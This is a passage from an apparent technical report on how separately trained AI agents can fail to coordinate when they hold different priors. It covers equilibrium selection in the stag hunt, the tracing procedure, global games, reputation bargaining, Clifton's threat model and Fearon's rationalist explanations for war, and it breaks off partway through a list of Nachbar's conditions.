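Game theorists have looked for a rule that would tell all players which equilibrium to expect. Two of the best-known rules disagree in the stag hunt, where each hunter either joins the hunt for a stag, which takes two people, or goes after a hare, which takes one. These payoffs come from a survey chapter by van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*:

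| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it gives every player more, so the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium. But hunting stag is risky because it yields nothing if the other hunter chooses hare. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability q expects 4q from stag and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from hare. Stag is therefore worth the risk only if q is at least 2/3.

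*Risk dominance* measures that gamble. For each equilibrium, it multiplies the amounts that the two players would each lose by being the only one to switch away. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. A hunter who abandons the stag loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product for stag is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who abandons the hare loses 2 − 0 = 2, so the product for hare is 2 × 2 = 4, and hare risk-dominates stag. In any two-by-two game with two such equilibria, adding the players' thresholds gives the same answer. An equilibrium is risk-dominant only if its thresholds sum to less than 1, and those for stag sum to 4/3.

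Neither rule selects an equilibrium in the asymmetric game. Player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S, so neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other. The products of the losses are also tied, at 4 × 1 for B and 2 × 2 for S. They tie because halving player 1's payoffs turns the game into a standard Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of (2, 1) and (1, 2), and risk dominance does not depend on the units of a player's payoffs.

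John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 general theory of equilibrium selection puts payoff dominance first and so selects stag, though they admitted that their case for it was not compelling. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that if the hunters agree beforehand to hunt stag, their agreement carries no information in this game. A hunter who plans to take the hare gets 3 if the other goes for the stag and only 2 otherwise, so it would say "let's hunt stag" just as a hunter who plans to hunt stag would. Harsanyi and Selten conceded that players can count on payoff dominance only if it is part of their idea of rationality from the start.

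Aumann's objection depends on the payoffs. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe an investment game in which each player also receives a small amount δ if the other invests, regardless of its own choice. If δ is zero or negative, neither player gains by talking the other into a bad investment, and there is an equilibrium in which both honestly report what they know and reach the efficient outcome. If δ is positive, that equilibrium disappears. A payoff term that has no effect on either agent's best action may therefore determine whether two companies' agents can use messages to settle which equilibrium to play.

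### Tracing a prior to an equilibrium

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance through a *tracing procedure*, which turns a prior about what everyone will do into an equilibrium. The players start with preliminary expectations *p*, and a number *t* rises from 0 to 1. At each value of t, player i evaluates its options with the payoff

uᵢ(t) = t × uᵢ(sᵢ, sⱼ) + (1 − t) × uᵢ(sᵢ, pⱼ),

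where sᵢ is its own strategy, sⱼ is the strategy that its counterpart now plans to play, and pⱼ is the prior about the counterpart. At t = 0, each player responds only to the prior. As t grows, it gives more weight to the counterpart's actual plan, and at t = 1 it is playing the original game. The procedure follows the equilibrium of this changing game from one end to the other. Van Damme suggests reading t as the players' confidence in the solution that they have reached so far.

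Take the asymmetric game, and let the prior that player 2 plays B be 0.5. At t = 0, player 1 plans B. Let the prior that player 1 plays B be 0.6, which is below player 2's threshold, so player 2 plans S. The plans clash, and as t rises each player feels the clash more. Player 1 gets 2(1 − t) from B and 2t + (1 − t) from S, which are equal at t = 1/3. Player 2 gets 0.8(1 − t) from S and t + 0.6(1 − t) from B, which are equal at t = 1/6. Player 2 therefore switches first. Once it has moved to B, player 1 no longer has a reason to leave B, and both end there. Changing only the prior about player 1 gives these results:

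| Prior that player 1 plays B | Player 1 would switch to S at | Player 2 would switch to B at | Both end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | t = 1/3 | t = 1/6 | B |
| 0.5 | t = 1/3 | t = 1/3 | undecided |
| 0.4 | t = 1/3 | t = 4/9 | S |

Suppose one developer traces from 0.6 and the other from 0.4. If player 1's developer uses 0.6, its system plays B while player 2's system plays S. If the priors are swapped, player 1's system plays S and player 2's plays B. In both cases the result is (0, 0), even though the developers use the same procedure, know the same payoffs and make no mistake.

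Working through the remaining cases shows that, in this game, the procedure ends at B if the prior probabilities of each player choosing B add up to more than 1, and at S if they add up to less. If two developers both set the prior for player 2 at 0.5, they would reach different equilibria with priors for player 1 of 0.51 and 0.49, but the same equilibrium with 0.6 and 0.95. The distance between two priors is therefore a poor guide to whether they are compatible.

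Averaging the priors may not help either. Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, finds that the set of priors leading to a given equilibrium need not be convex, so a blend of two priors from the set can fall outside it. In the stag hunt, suppose one developer's prior is that player 1 hunts stag with probability 0.45 and player 2 does so with certainty, while the other developer's prior swaps these probabilities. Both priors lead to hare, but their average gives each player a probability of 0.725, which is above the threshold of 2/3, so it leads to stag. If one developer adopted the average as a compromise and the other kept its original prior, they would create a clash that had not existed before.

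Harsanyi and Selten specified how to choose the prior. To choose between two equilibria, each player imagines that its counterpart already has some belief about which one is the solution, and treats every such belief as equally likely. In the stag hunt, a counterpart chooses stag only if its belief in stag is above 2/3, which happens a third of the time, so the prior for stag is 1/3 and the procedure leads to hare. In the asymmetric game, the same method gives a prior of 2/3 for player 1 choosing B and 1/3 for player 2. These add up to exactly 1, the dividing line, so the theory uses the midpoint between the two equilibria, which is the undecided row of the table. A refined version of the procedure, which slightly penalises putting very little weight on any action, resolves the tie by having both players randomise. Player 1 plays B two thirds of the time and player 2 plays B one third of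 the time. They match in four rounds out of nine and average about 1.33 and 0.67, so each does worse than in its less favoured equilibrium.

That poor result follows from Harsanyi and Selten's requirement that the solution depend only on the mathematical structure of the game, which treats the two players alike up to a change of units. A rule that favours the seller, or whoever moved first, would do much better, but it would have to use context that the theory excludes. The procedure also becomes less definite outside small games. In *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium*, Cao and Dang (2022) note that with more than two players the standard version can select an equilibrium that does not survive small mistakes. In *Equilibrium Selection in Stochastic Games*, Herings and Peeters consider several ways to extend the procedure to games that move through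 changing states, as the Coin Game does, and find only one that is consistent with the original. Two developers who both said they used "the tracing procedure" might therefore still have to compare versions.

### A little noise about the payoffs

The tracing procedure needs a prior about behaviour, whereas *global games* begin with uncertainty about payoffs, and expectations about behaviour follow from it. Each player sees the true payoffs with a small error and knows that its counterpart does too. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that, in two-by-two games, players who rule out dominated strategies step by step must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium once the errors are small enough.

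Van Damme's survey shows the mechanism in the stag hunt. A hare is worth x to each hunter when both go for one, and x + 1 to a hunter whose partner goes for the stag. In the table above, x = 2. If x is below 0, hunting stag is better whatever the partner does, and if x is above 3, hunting hare is better whatever the partner does. Between 0 and 3, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

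Consider a hunter who reads x as exactly 3. It thinks that its partner is as likely to have a higher reading as a lower one, and a partner with a higher reading will hunt hare. The chance that the partner hunts stag is then at most one half, so stag pays at most 2 and hare pays at least 3. Hare is clearly better at 3, and it must still be better at readings slightly below 3. But now a hunter with one of those readings can make the same argument about a partner whose reading is a little higher, and the region in which hare is the only sensible choice spreads downwards. A matching argument spreads stag upwards from 0. The two regions meet where an even chance leaves a hunter indifferent:

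4 × ½ = ½ + x, so x = 3/2.

When x is above 3/2, both hunt hare. At x = 2, they do so even though each is almost certain that both would be better off hunting stag, and neither thinks hare is the dominant choice. They choose hare because each worries about the other's worries, in a chain that extends to payoffs far from those either saw.

Morris and Shin turn this into a simple rule for symmetric games with two actions. Each player assumes that the share of others who will take an action is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and chooses the best response. As the errors shrink, the prior about the payoffs stops mattering, so the rule works even if players disagree about which payoffs were likely to begin with. But the outcome can be inefficient. In their basic investment game, a player who invests gets θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, while a player who stays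 out gets 0. Both would gain from investing together whenever θ is above 0, but they invest only when it is above ½.

This only partly helps separately trained systems. Morris and Shin assume that the players have common knowledge of how the errors arise, which two developers who each estimate payoffs from their own data lack. The asymmetric game is also exactly at the point where neither B nor S is risk-dominant. If B were worth 4.1 to player 1 instead of 4, B would be risk-dominant, and at 3.9 S would be. Two developers who had both committed to risk dominance would therefore select different equilibria if their estimates of this value fell on opposite sides of 4.

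With more than two players, two well-founded selection methods can disagree. Suppose that each of three hunters can take a hare worth a certain x or go for the stag, which pays 1 if all three go for it and nothing otherwise. Van Damme shows that, with *n* hunters, risk dominance, computed by tracing, favours the stag when (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is above x, while slight noise in what players know about the payoffs favours it when x is below 1/n. With three hunters, these cut-offs are about 0.38 and 0.33, so at x = 0.35 risk dominance favours the stag and noise favours the hare. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions in games where each player's incentive to raise its action grows as others raise theirs. However, the equilibrium selected may depend on fine details of the noise.

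### Beliefs about beliefs

Global games predict a unique outcome because they assume one particular kind of doubt, and other kinds of doubt, no larger, lead to other outcomes. An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about the counterpart that allows only actions the counterpart could justify in the same way. In the asymmetric game, B and S are rationalizable for both players. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) shows that for any rationalizable action, a slight change in the player's beliefs can make it the only rationalizable one.

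A chain of imagined players shows how beliefs about the counterpart can decide which equilibrium is played. The chain starts with a player 1 for whom B is best whatever the counterpart does. A player 2 who is certain of facing that player chooses B. A player 1 who has the ordinary payoffs and is certain of facing that player 2 also chooses B. After twenty such steps, the players have the ordinary payoffs, are certain that the counterpart has them, are certain that the counterpart is certain of this, and so on through many levels, but B is still their only rationalizable choice. If the chain starts instead with a player for whom S is always best, S is the only rationalizable choice. Two systems could therefore have the same payoffs and the same beliefs at every level anyone would think to check, yet one would have to choose B and the other S.

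Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that an equilibrium refinement's predictions are robust to small errors about beliefs only if they hold for every rationalizable strategy. In the asymmetric game, that leaves no predictions. Their *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* extends the argument to repeated play, where it makes it harder to narrow down the many outcomes the folk theorem allows. For every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least its security level, some slight change in beliefs makes that pair the only rationalizable one.

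The theorem allows for a very wide range of beliefs among players. In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) points out that it essentially drops every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, which in many settings is more than a sensible test of robustness requires. If everyone knew for certain that no player has B as its best choice regardless of what the others do, the chain above could not start. A trained network also probably has nothing like a twentieth-order belief. The result limits what theory can predict about a pair of systems, even from nearly complete knowledge of their beliefs, but it is only weak evidence that real pairs will behave erratically.

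### A counterpart that might never give in

In bargaining, the most important belief is often about whether the other side will ever concede. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two players who divide a pie of size 1. Player i demands a share αᵢ, and the demands are incompatible (α₁ + α₂ > 1). With probability zᵢ, player i is stubborn and never accepts less than its demand. Otherwise it is rational but can pretend to be stubborn. Player i discounts the future at rate rᵢ. Whoever concedes gets what the other's demand leaves over, so the players compete to outlast each other.

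A rational player 1 is willing to wait a moment longer only if the cost of delay equals the expected gain. Delay costs it r₁(1 − α₂) per unit of time, since 1 − α₂ is what it could have by conceding now. If player 2 concedes at the rate λ₂, waiting gains player 1 the difference between its demand and that fallback, α₁ − (1 − α₂), at the same rate. Setting the two equal, and doing likewise for player 2, gives

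λ₂ = r₁(1 − α₂) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1) and λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1).

Each player's rate of concession thus depends on the *other's* impatience, because its job is to keep the other indifferent. Stubborn players never concede, so as time passes without a concession each side becomes surer that the other is stubborn. If nobody concedes at the outset, player i is known to be stubborn by the time

Tᵢ = −ln(zᵢ) / λᵢ.

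The two sides must reach that point together. If player 1 were certainly stubborn while player 2 might still be rational, a rational player 2 would give in at once, and player 1, foreseeing this, would not have conceded just beforehand. The player with the larger T therefore has to catch up by conceding immediately with some probability. If that is player 2, the probability is

F₂(0) = 1 − z₂ × e^(λ₂T₁) = 1 − z₂ × z₁^(−λ₂/λ₁).

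Suppose that the players make equal demands and are equally patient, so that λ₁ = λ₂, and that player 1 is stubborn with probability 10% and player 2 with probability 1%. Player 2 then concedes at once with overall probability 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9. Because a stubborn player never concedes, a rational player 2 concedes at once with probability 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. If player 2 does not concede at once, the probability that it is stubborn rises from 1% to 10%, the same as player 1's, and each player then waits for the other to concede.

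With demands of 0.6 each, a rational player 1 expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a rational player 2 expects 0.4. If both were stubborn with probability 10%, neither would concede at the outset, each would expect 0.4, and delay would waste a fifth of the pie. Less is therefore wasted when one player has a clearly stronger reputation for stubbornness than when their reputations are equal. Suppose a developer's systems and their rivals are all believed to be stubborn with probability 1%. The developer could raise its rational systems' expected share from 0.4 to 0.58 by making stubborn ones more common, if its rivals noticed and did not respond in kind.

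The formula applies to the booking from the start of the report if the agents may wait instead of walking away. The traveller's agent demands half of the $90 and the site's agent demands two thirds. With equal patience r, the traveller's agent concedes at the rate 3r and the site's at 2r. If each is stubborn with probability 1%, the site's agent is in the weaker position because it demands more, and it concedes immediately with probability 1 − 0.01^(1/3), or about 78%. But if 10% of site agents and 1% of travellers' agents are stubborn, the traveller's agent concedes immediately instead, with probability about 68%. *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes by Levin (2006), identifies the weaker side by comparing the concession rates alone, which works only when the probabilities of stubbornness are equal.

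Abreu and Gul's model also selects an outcome. If there are many possible stubborn demands and the chance of any stubbornness shrinks towards zero at a similar pace on both sides, delay disappears and the players' shares become inversely proportional to their impatience. Equally patient players split the pie evenly. The order and timing of offers hardly matter as long as both players can make them often. Levin describes a later model by Abreu and Pearce in which small chances of commitment select a single payoff pair in a game that otherwise has a folk theorem. Weinstein and Yildiz found the reverse for repeated games, because the models allow different doubts.

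### Which results need a common prior

A player can calculate a belief threshold without a common prior because it depends only on that player's own payoffs. Risk dominance doesn't require a common prior either if both players know the payoffs and have adopted risk dominance as their rule. In global games, the prior about payoffs loses its influence as the players' errors in observing those payoffs shrink, so they need less agreement about the prior, but they still have to share an understanding of how the errors arise.

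The tracing procedure needs a common prior. Liu states this as an assumption, and the clash between 0.6 and 0.4 shows what happens without it. Harsanyi and Selten's recipe supplies such a prior, but only if all the players have adopted the recipe. The problem that Weinstein and Yildiz raise remains even with a common prior, because the altered beliefs can themselves come from a model that has one, as they show in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games*.

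Abreu and Gul's result depends the most on this assumption. It requires both players to know the probabilities of stubbornness, z₁ and z₂, and to know that the other knows them. Suppose each developer trained its system in a market where its own kind had the tougher reputation. Each system believes the other sees it as 10% likely to be stubborn, and sees the other as 1% likely. If both demand 0.6 of a pie of size 1, each expects the other to concede immediately with probability 0.9 and values the negotiation at 0.58, so their expectations add up to 1.16. Neither concedes at the start. Each then raises its estimate of the other's stubbornness to 10%, and both wait, with the negotiation now worth 0.4 to each. The failure to agree immediately would look like bad luck to each developer, because under its own model that outcome had a one in ten chance.

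## How different priors lead to carried-out threats

Agents that misjudge each other's stubbornness lose time and some of the value they are bargaining over. If one of them can threaten damage, the same kind of misjudgement can lead to losses far larger than what was in dispute. Clifton's April 2020 post uses such a threat to illustrate the prior selection problem.

### Bayesian Nash equilibrium and the common prior

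In a game with private information, player i's strategy σᵢ names an action for every type θᵢ that the player might have. Let p be the prior over the possible combinations of types. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* with two players, σᵢ(θᵢ) is, for each type, the action aᵢ that maximises the expected payoff

sum over θⱼ of p(θⱼ | θᵢ) × uᵢ(aᵢ, σⱼ(θⱼ), θᵢ, θⱼ),

where p(θⱼ | θᵢ) is the probability of the counterpart's type, given the player's own.

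The p in this formula has no subscript because all the players share it. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) calls this the *common prior assumption*. Players may still have different probabilities, but only because they have learned different things. Aumann notes that a modeller makes the assumption just by writing "let p be the probability" without saying whose probability it is.

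### A threat that fails

In Clifton's model, a threatener demands resources from a target. A *committed* threatener will carry out its threat if the target refuses, and an uncommitted one will not. The target cannot tell which kind it faces.

Suppose a supplier's agent tells a factory's agent to pay a surcharge or lose its deliveries. The surcharge would cost the factory 10 and a stoppage would cost it 100. Let c be the factory agent's credence, or subjective probability, that the supplier is committed. Refusing costs 100c on average, so the factory pays only if c is above 10/100, or 0.1. The supplier gains 10 if the factory pays, but a stoppage would cost it 50 in lost business. A committed supplier therefore makes the threat only if it expects the factory to pay, which depends on its estimate of c. Each cell below shows what happens when the supplier is committed:

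| | Factory's credence is 0.05 | Factory's credence is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier estimates it at 0.05 | no threat | no threat |
| Supplier estimates it at 0.2 | threat, refusal, stoppage | threat, factory pays |

In the bottom left cell, both agents act sensibly given their beliefs, yet together they lose 150 over a payment of 10. With the opposite error, in the top right cell, the supplier only misses a chance to extort money. A stoppage happens only when the factory's credence is below the threshold of 0.1 and the supplier's estimate is above it.

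A shared prior rules out the bottom left cell. If both sides have a prior of 0.05, the supplier knows the factory would refuse, so it stays silent. If both have a prior of 0.2, the factory pays. The supplier already knows whether it is committed, so its own prior about that doesn't matter. The stoppage comes from the supplier's mistaken belief about the factory's credence, and correcting that belief would prevent it even if the factory were badly wrong about suppliers.

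### What the target learns from the threat

The model takes c as given when the factory decides, and leaves out what the factory might learn from receiving a threat at all. Suppose that committed suppliers always threaten and uncommitted ones bluff with probability b. A factory that starts at 0.05 should then raise its credence to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95b).

If every uncommitted supplier bluffs, the threat carries no information and the factory's credence that the supplier is committed stays at 0.05. The credence rises to 1 if none of them bluffs, and it passes 0.1 if fewer than about 47% do. Above 0.1, the factory pays and there is no stoppage. Updating can therefore prevent a stoppage between systems with mismatched priors, but only if the factory expects bluffing to be rare enough, and separate training might also lead to different beliefs about that.

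Updating also means that a shared prior doesn't guarantee that the two sides avoid a stoppage, because they may still expect different equilibria. Suppose both start from a prior of 0.2 and bluffing costs nothing. In one equilibrium, all suppliers threaten, so the factory's credence stays at 0.2 and it pays. In another, only uncommitted suppliers threaten, so the factory rightly treats every threat as a bluff and refuses. Committed suppliers don't threaten in this equilibrium because they would lose 50 if the factory refused. If training prepared a committed supplier for the first equilibrium and the factory for the second, the supplier threatens, the factory refuses, and a stoppage follows.

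The supplier in the table also works from a single estimate of c. A more realistic supplier would be unsure of c, and would threaten whenever 10 times the chance of payment exceeded 50 times the chance of refusal, which happens when the chance of payment is above 5/6. Even with accurate probabilities, it could have up to one in six of its threats refused.

### Conflict with a shared prior

Political scientists have studied this kind of calculated risk between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states that know war is costly fail to find a settlement that both would prefer. In one of his examples, two states divide $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no split can satisfy both. With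 these costs, settlement becomes impossible once the states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.4.

Fearon then shows that states can agree about the odds and still fight. Suppose the odds are even and state A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. Both states know that B's cost of fighting is $10 with probability 40% and $40 with probability 60%, but only B knows which it is. B would settle for $40 in the first case and $10 in the second, so A can be sure of getting $60 if it demands that much. If A demands $90 instead, it succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fights for an expected $30, for an average of $66. A does better on average by accepting a 40% risk of war, although the states share a prior and neither has made a mistake.

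Asking B about its costs would not help, because B would claim low costs whether or not it had them. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. Fearon argues that a warning is informative only if it is costly enough to deter a state with less resolve from giving it. Mobilising troops meets that test, but only by creating a real risk of war. Disclosing an advantage can also destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning, while Russian leaders were almost sure that Russia would win. Japan could not explain its estimate without giving away its plans.

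*War Is in the Error Term* replies that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. In the $100 example, A makes the same demand whether or not the dispute ends in war. Likewise, a developer who investigated a failed negotiation between agents might find nothing to distinguish it from the successful ones.

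Conflict does not always require private information either. Fearon's other main explanation is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal that both would like. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) shows that when three parties dispute a common policy, even full information and binding agreements may not prevent war. For example, the possible policies could be points on a line, with each state's loss equal to the distance between the policy it wants and the one adopted. States 1, 2 and 3 want 0, 0.1 and 1, and they are equally strong. War adds a loss of 0.05 for states 1 and 3 and 0.2 for state 2, and the winner sets the policy.

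State 3 prefers a war against state 1 alone. It would win half the time, with an expected loss of 0.55 including the harm from fighting, and state 2 would stay out because it would lose more by joining than it would gain. State 3 therefore rejects any policy below 0.45. State 1 would rather attack state 2. State 3 would then join, and there would be a two-thirds chance that the winner was state 1 or its near neighbour. State 1's expected loss would be about 0.42, so it rejects any policy above that, and no policy satisfies both states. With only two states, there is only one possible war, and there is always a settlement that both prefer to it.

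In the historical data that Gallop cites, about 15% of militarised disputes with more than two parties became wars, compared with 2% of two-party disputes. Serious disputes may attract more parties, so the gap does not measure the effect of adding a party. The result does not extend to dividing money or goods, where three fully informed parties can always find a split that all prefer to fighting. For AI systems, it is therefore more relevant to a dispute over a shared standard or rule than to a three-way sale.

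### Must rational agents share a prior?

If rationality alone required a common prior, sufficiently capable systems would share one without any agreement between their developers. Aumann comes close to that position. He argues that tastes are personal, but that it makes sense to ask for an unbiased probability, and that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different ones. He also argues that the theory rules out very little without common priors. He gives a zero-sum game in which optimal play earns one player 1 and the other −1, yet players with different priors can each expect to gain 3. Aumann sees this as a conceptual inconsistency that hides the real conflict of interests. Systems trained separately could hold such incompatible expectations. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes that anything can happen without common priors.

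*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (Morris, 1995) uses this result to challenge the assumption that people share a prior. Apparently rational people do disagree in public, so Morris concludes that an assumption that rules this out will miss important features of the world.

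Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, answers that the theorem has conditions its famous statement omits, including common knowledge of which prior the two people share. Lederman constructs cases where two people share a prior, know each other's current probabilities and still disagree. This defends common priors against Morris, but it also means that sharing a prior may not prevent carried-out threats. Even if the factory and the supplier both put the chance of commitment at 0.05 for suppliers in general, a stoppage would still occur if the supplier thought the factory's figure was 0.2. Aumann's framework rules out that error because it assumes that all the players know each player's prior.

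In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Faruk Gul objects to the assumption that players share a prior. If the model describes only what they believe now about the world and each other, there was no earlier stage at which they held a prior, and it is unclear what sharing one would mean. If there was an earlier stage, nothing in Bayesian reasoning requires players to have agreed then. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, try to give the assumption a meaning when there is no earlier stage. A trained network does have an earlier stage, its state before it meets its counterpart, but rival developers have no reason to produce networks that start in the same state.

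Hanson (2006) argues that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. On that view, an agent should doubt its figure of 0.05 if it learns that the figure reflects an arbitrary choice of training partners and that another choice would have produced 0.2. Developers might therefore narrow the gap between their systems' priors by disclosing how they trained them, if the systems could reason about that information and act on it.

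Even if Aumann is right, his argument covers only agents with the same information, and rival companies' systems have different information. Fearon accepts the same standard of rationality, so he treats different conclusions from identical facts as a sign of *bounded rationality*, meaning limits on how well an agent can handle a complex problem. He sets such cases aside because he wants explanations that apply to fully rational states. These cases matter a great deal for trained systems, which do have those limits.

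### When the sides are playing different games

Two agents can compare priors only if they are considering the same possibilities. Clifton notes that they might model the situation as entirely different games, and cites work on *hypergames*, including P. G. Bennett's 1980 paper *Hypergames: developing a model of conflict*. A hypergame describes a conflict as several games, one for each player's view of it. The players may disagree about who is involved, which actions are available or what each side wants.

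Suppose the factory's agent has learned to treat every demand for a surcharge as an opening offer. In its game, it can accept, refuse or make a counter-offer, and the worst that refusal can bring is a higher price. The supplier's game also includes a stoppage. The factory's agent has never considered that the supplier might be committed to one, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Representing this as a credence of zero would not help, because Bayesian updating can never raise a probability from zero. The supplier may take the refusal as a considered judgement that it is bluffing. The developers therefore have to make sure both agents recognise the same possibilities before they can give them a common prior.

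### Fitting one credence to shared data

Developers could in principle design their agents to form identical beliefs from public information, but this would require close coordination over how the agents learn. Clifton proposes something narrower for high-stakes encounters. The developers agree in advance on a *loss function* L, a rule that scores how badly a credence fits a set of data. When an encounter begins, both agents take the data H that both have observed and adopt

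c* = the value of c that minimises L(c, H).

Suppose both sides have records of 200 earlier threats that targets refused, 16 of which the threatener carried out. If L is the sum of squared errors, c* is 16/200, or 0.08. The supplier can do the same calculation as the factory, so it knows the factory will refuse and makes no threat.

Clifton objects to the seemingly simpler scheme of averaging the credences the agents report, because the target would understate its own. If the factory's credence is 0.15 and the supplier reports 0.18, an honest report from the factory makes the average 0.165, and the factory pays. By reporting zero, the factory lowers the average to 0.09 and pays nothing. The supplier has the opposite incentive and would report 1. With reports of zero and 1, the average is 0.5 whatever either side believes, so the factory always pays, and its developer would have no reason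 to accept the scheme.

Using data removes the agents' chance to lie about their beliefs, but the developers still have to choose L, and the choice affects who pays:

| Loss function | Common credence from the same 200 threats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.08 | no threat |
| Squared error, with carried-out threats counted twice | 0.148 | factory pays |
| Absolute error | 0 | no threat |

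A supplier's developer could defend the second rule by saying that overlooking a real threat is worse than overlooking a bluff. A factory's developer would prefer either of the other rules. The two developers would also disagree over which earlier threats were similar enough to include.

Both sides could also try to change the data. Fearon describes states that fight a costly war to appear more resolved in later disputes, and some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. Under the squared-error rule, five more carried-out threats would raise the common credence from 0.08 to 21/205, or 0.102. The supplier's side would lose 50 on each threat, or 250 in total, and would recover this from the next 25 factories to pay. Someone on the factories' side could then stage six harmless bluffs to bring the figure back below 0.1, to 0.0995. The record also stops growing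 once the figure is above 0.1, because every factory pays and nobody finds out which suppliers were committed.

In Clifton's model, the common credence prevents a stoppage even if it is inaccurate, as long as both agents use it. But it does not prevent extortion. At a credence of 0.148, the factory pays every supplier that threatens it, including the uncommitted ones, which gives developers a reason to build more systems that make threats. Surrogate goals, another proposed remedy, would aim to make a carried-out threat less harmful.

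Clifton does not say how an agent should decide whether to use such a procedure in a given encounter, though he suggests that a threatener might use it if it thought a mismatch was likely enough. But if the figure is 0.08, the procedure gives the supplier nothing that it could not get by staying silent. If the figure is 0.148, a factory whose own credence is 0.05 has to pay 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. Once the figure is known, one side will usually want to abandon the procedure, so the developers would have to bind their agents to it before they knew which side it would favour.

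## Whether systems can learn accurate beliefs about each other

Two systems that deal with each other often can observe what happens and correct their expectations. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which this kind of learning brings players into equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach can still depend on their priors, so even extensive experience doesn't necessarily make the choice of prior unimportant.

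### What repetition can teach

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players repeat a game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, starts with a prior over the strategies its counterpart might follow, updates that prior by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its beliefs. A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the counterpart actually follows. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players' forecasts become accurate and play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

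A tiny grain is enough because a Bayesian player can be surprised only a limited number of times. Suppose the counterpart's true strategy does not randomise and the player's prior gives it probability w. The probability that the player assigned in advance to the counterpart's sequence of moves so far can then never fall below w. Each time the counterpart makes a move that the player thought no more likely than not, the probability of the sequence falls by at least half, so this can happen at most log₂(1/w) times. If w is one in a million, the limit is 19. The limit does not determine when the surprises will come or how much harm they will do. One misjudged threat might matter even if nineteen misjudged room prices would hardly matter.

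*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the theorem with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each strategy it considers, a player cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Two players who best-respond to priors over these strategies end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

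Clifton's payoffs (−1 each for cooperating, −2 each for defecting, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim) show how the prior decides between the two. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and suppose each player gives probability g to a counterpart that never defects first and 1 − g to one that always defects. Against the first kind, cooperating averages −1 and defecting averages −1.8. Against the second, cooperating at the start averages −2.1 and defecting averages −2. Cooperation is therefore a best response if

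0.8g ≥ 0.1(1 − g), so g ≥ 1/9.

Two players with g = 0.2 cooperate forever, and two with g = 0.05 defect forever. In both pairs, the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth and the players learn to predict each other perfectly, but the second pair loses twice as much in every round. If a player with g = 0.2 meets one with g = 0.05, the player with g = 0.2 loses 3 in the first round, and both then defect forever.

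Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore does nothing to solve the equilibrium selection problem that the folk theorems raise. The survey article *Belief Learning* adds that players learn only about situations that arise. A player can come to forecast all actual play accurately and still be badly wrong forever about how its counterpart would respond to a move that nobody makes.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to guarantee

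The Prisoner's Dilemma example works because the best response to a prior over those strategies is always one of them. Leike and colleagues note that this no longer holds if the prior also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the counterpart's last move. The best response can then be a strategy the prior leaves out, so two players who share this prior may each play a strategy the other has ruled out.

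Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, shows how general the difficulty is. He considers a set of strategies for each player and three conditions:

- *Learnability*: if both players use strategies from their sets, each learns to predict the other.
- *Richness*: a set that contains one strategy also contains certain variations on it. The set of all strategies that remember the last k rounds is rich enough.
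- *Consistency*: each player's set contains a best response to that player's beliefs.

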